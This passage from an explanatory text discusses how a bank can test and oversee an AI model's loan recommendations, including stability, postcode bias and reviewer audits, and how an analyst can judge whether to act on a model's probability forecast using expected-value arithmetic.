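The recommendation is stable and agrees with the verdict the employee reached independently. The missed payments and the debt both had a large effect, so the bank can cite them in its letter. It can also give the applicant something to act on by adding that the model would usually have recommended approval if the debt had been a quarter lower. Changing the postcode made a difference of one point, with a 95% range from about −3 to +5. But a small influence of the postcode would not show up in a file this weak, so the bank also needs the tests on borderline files.

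If the model had declined the original file in only 120 of the 200 runs, the verdict on any one run would depend largely on chance. The bank should then treat the model as having made no recommendation, and the employee should decide and give her own reasons. If changing the postcode had reduced the refusals to 110, the bank should discard the recommendation, even if the model's stated reasons were sensible, and check other files from the same district. If the employee's verdict differs from the model's, a colleague who has seen neither can decide.

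The bank should not use the model for loans at all if a gap between groups persists after attempts to correct it, or if the provider can change the model without warning, which would invalidate the bank's tests. It should also check whether its reviewers catch errors, by inserting some recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many they overturn. If they overturn hardly any, they are approving almost everything the model recommends. If an ordinary scorecard predicts repayment about as well, the bank should use the scorecard, because it is much easier to explain.

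### Whether to act on the forecast

For the analyst, how much to rely on "70% likely" depends on what she would do with it. Suppose a contract pays €100 if the central bank cuts its rate by the end of June, and costs €65. If $p$ is the probability of a cut, her expected gain in euros is

$$100\,p - 65.$$

At 70% she expects to gain €5, and at 60% to lose €5. Suppose the model's forecasts average 68% over repeated runs, its answer to the opposite question implies 56%, and 60% of the events it put at 70% on similar questions have happened. Her estimates then range from 56% to 68%, and her expected result from a loss of €9 to a gain of €3. She can't tell from the model's answers whether buying is worthwhile. She would do better to look for independent evidence or leave the contract alone, since even the highest estimate offers little gain.

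If the same contract cost €30, she would expect to gain between €26 and €38. Buying would be a mistake only if the forecast were wrong by far more than any of her checks suggests. She could reasonably act on it without knowing how the model arrived at 70%, provided that the model had a record on similar questions. Without such a record, she would have no good estimate of how wrong the forecast could be, and buying would be a gamble even at €30.
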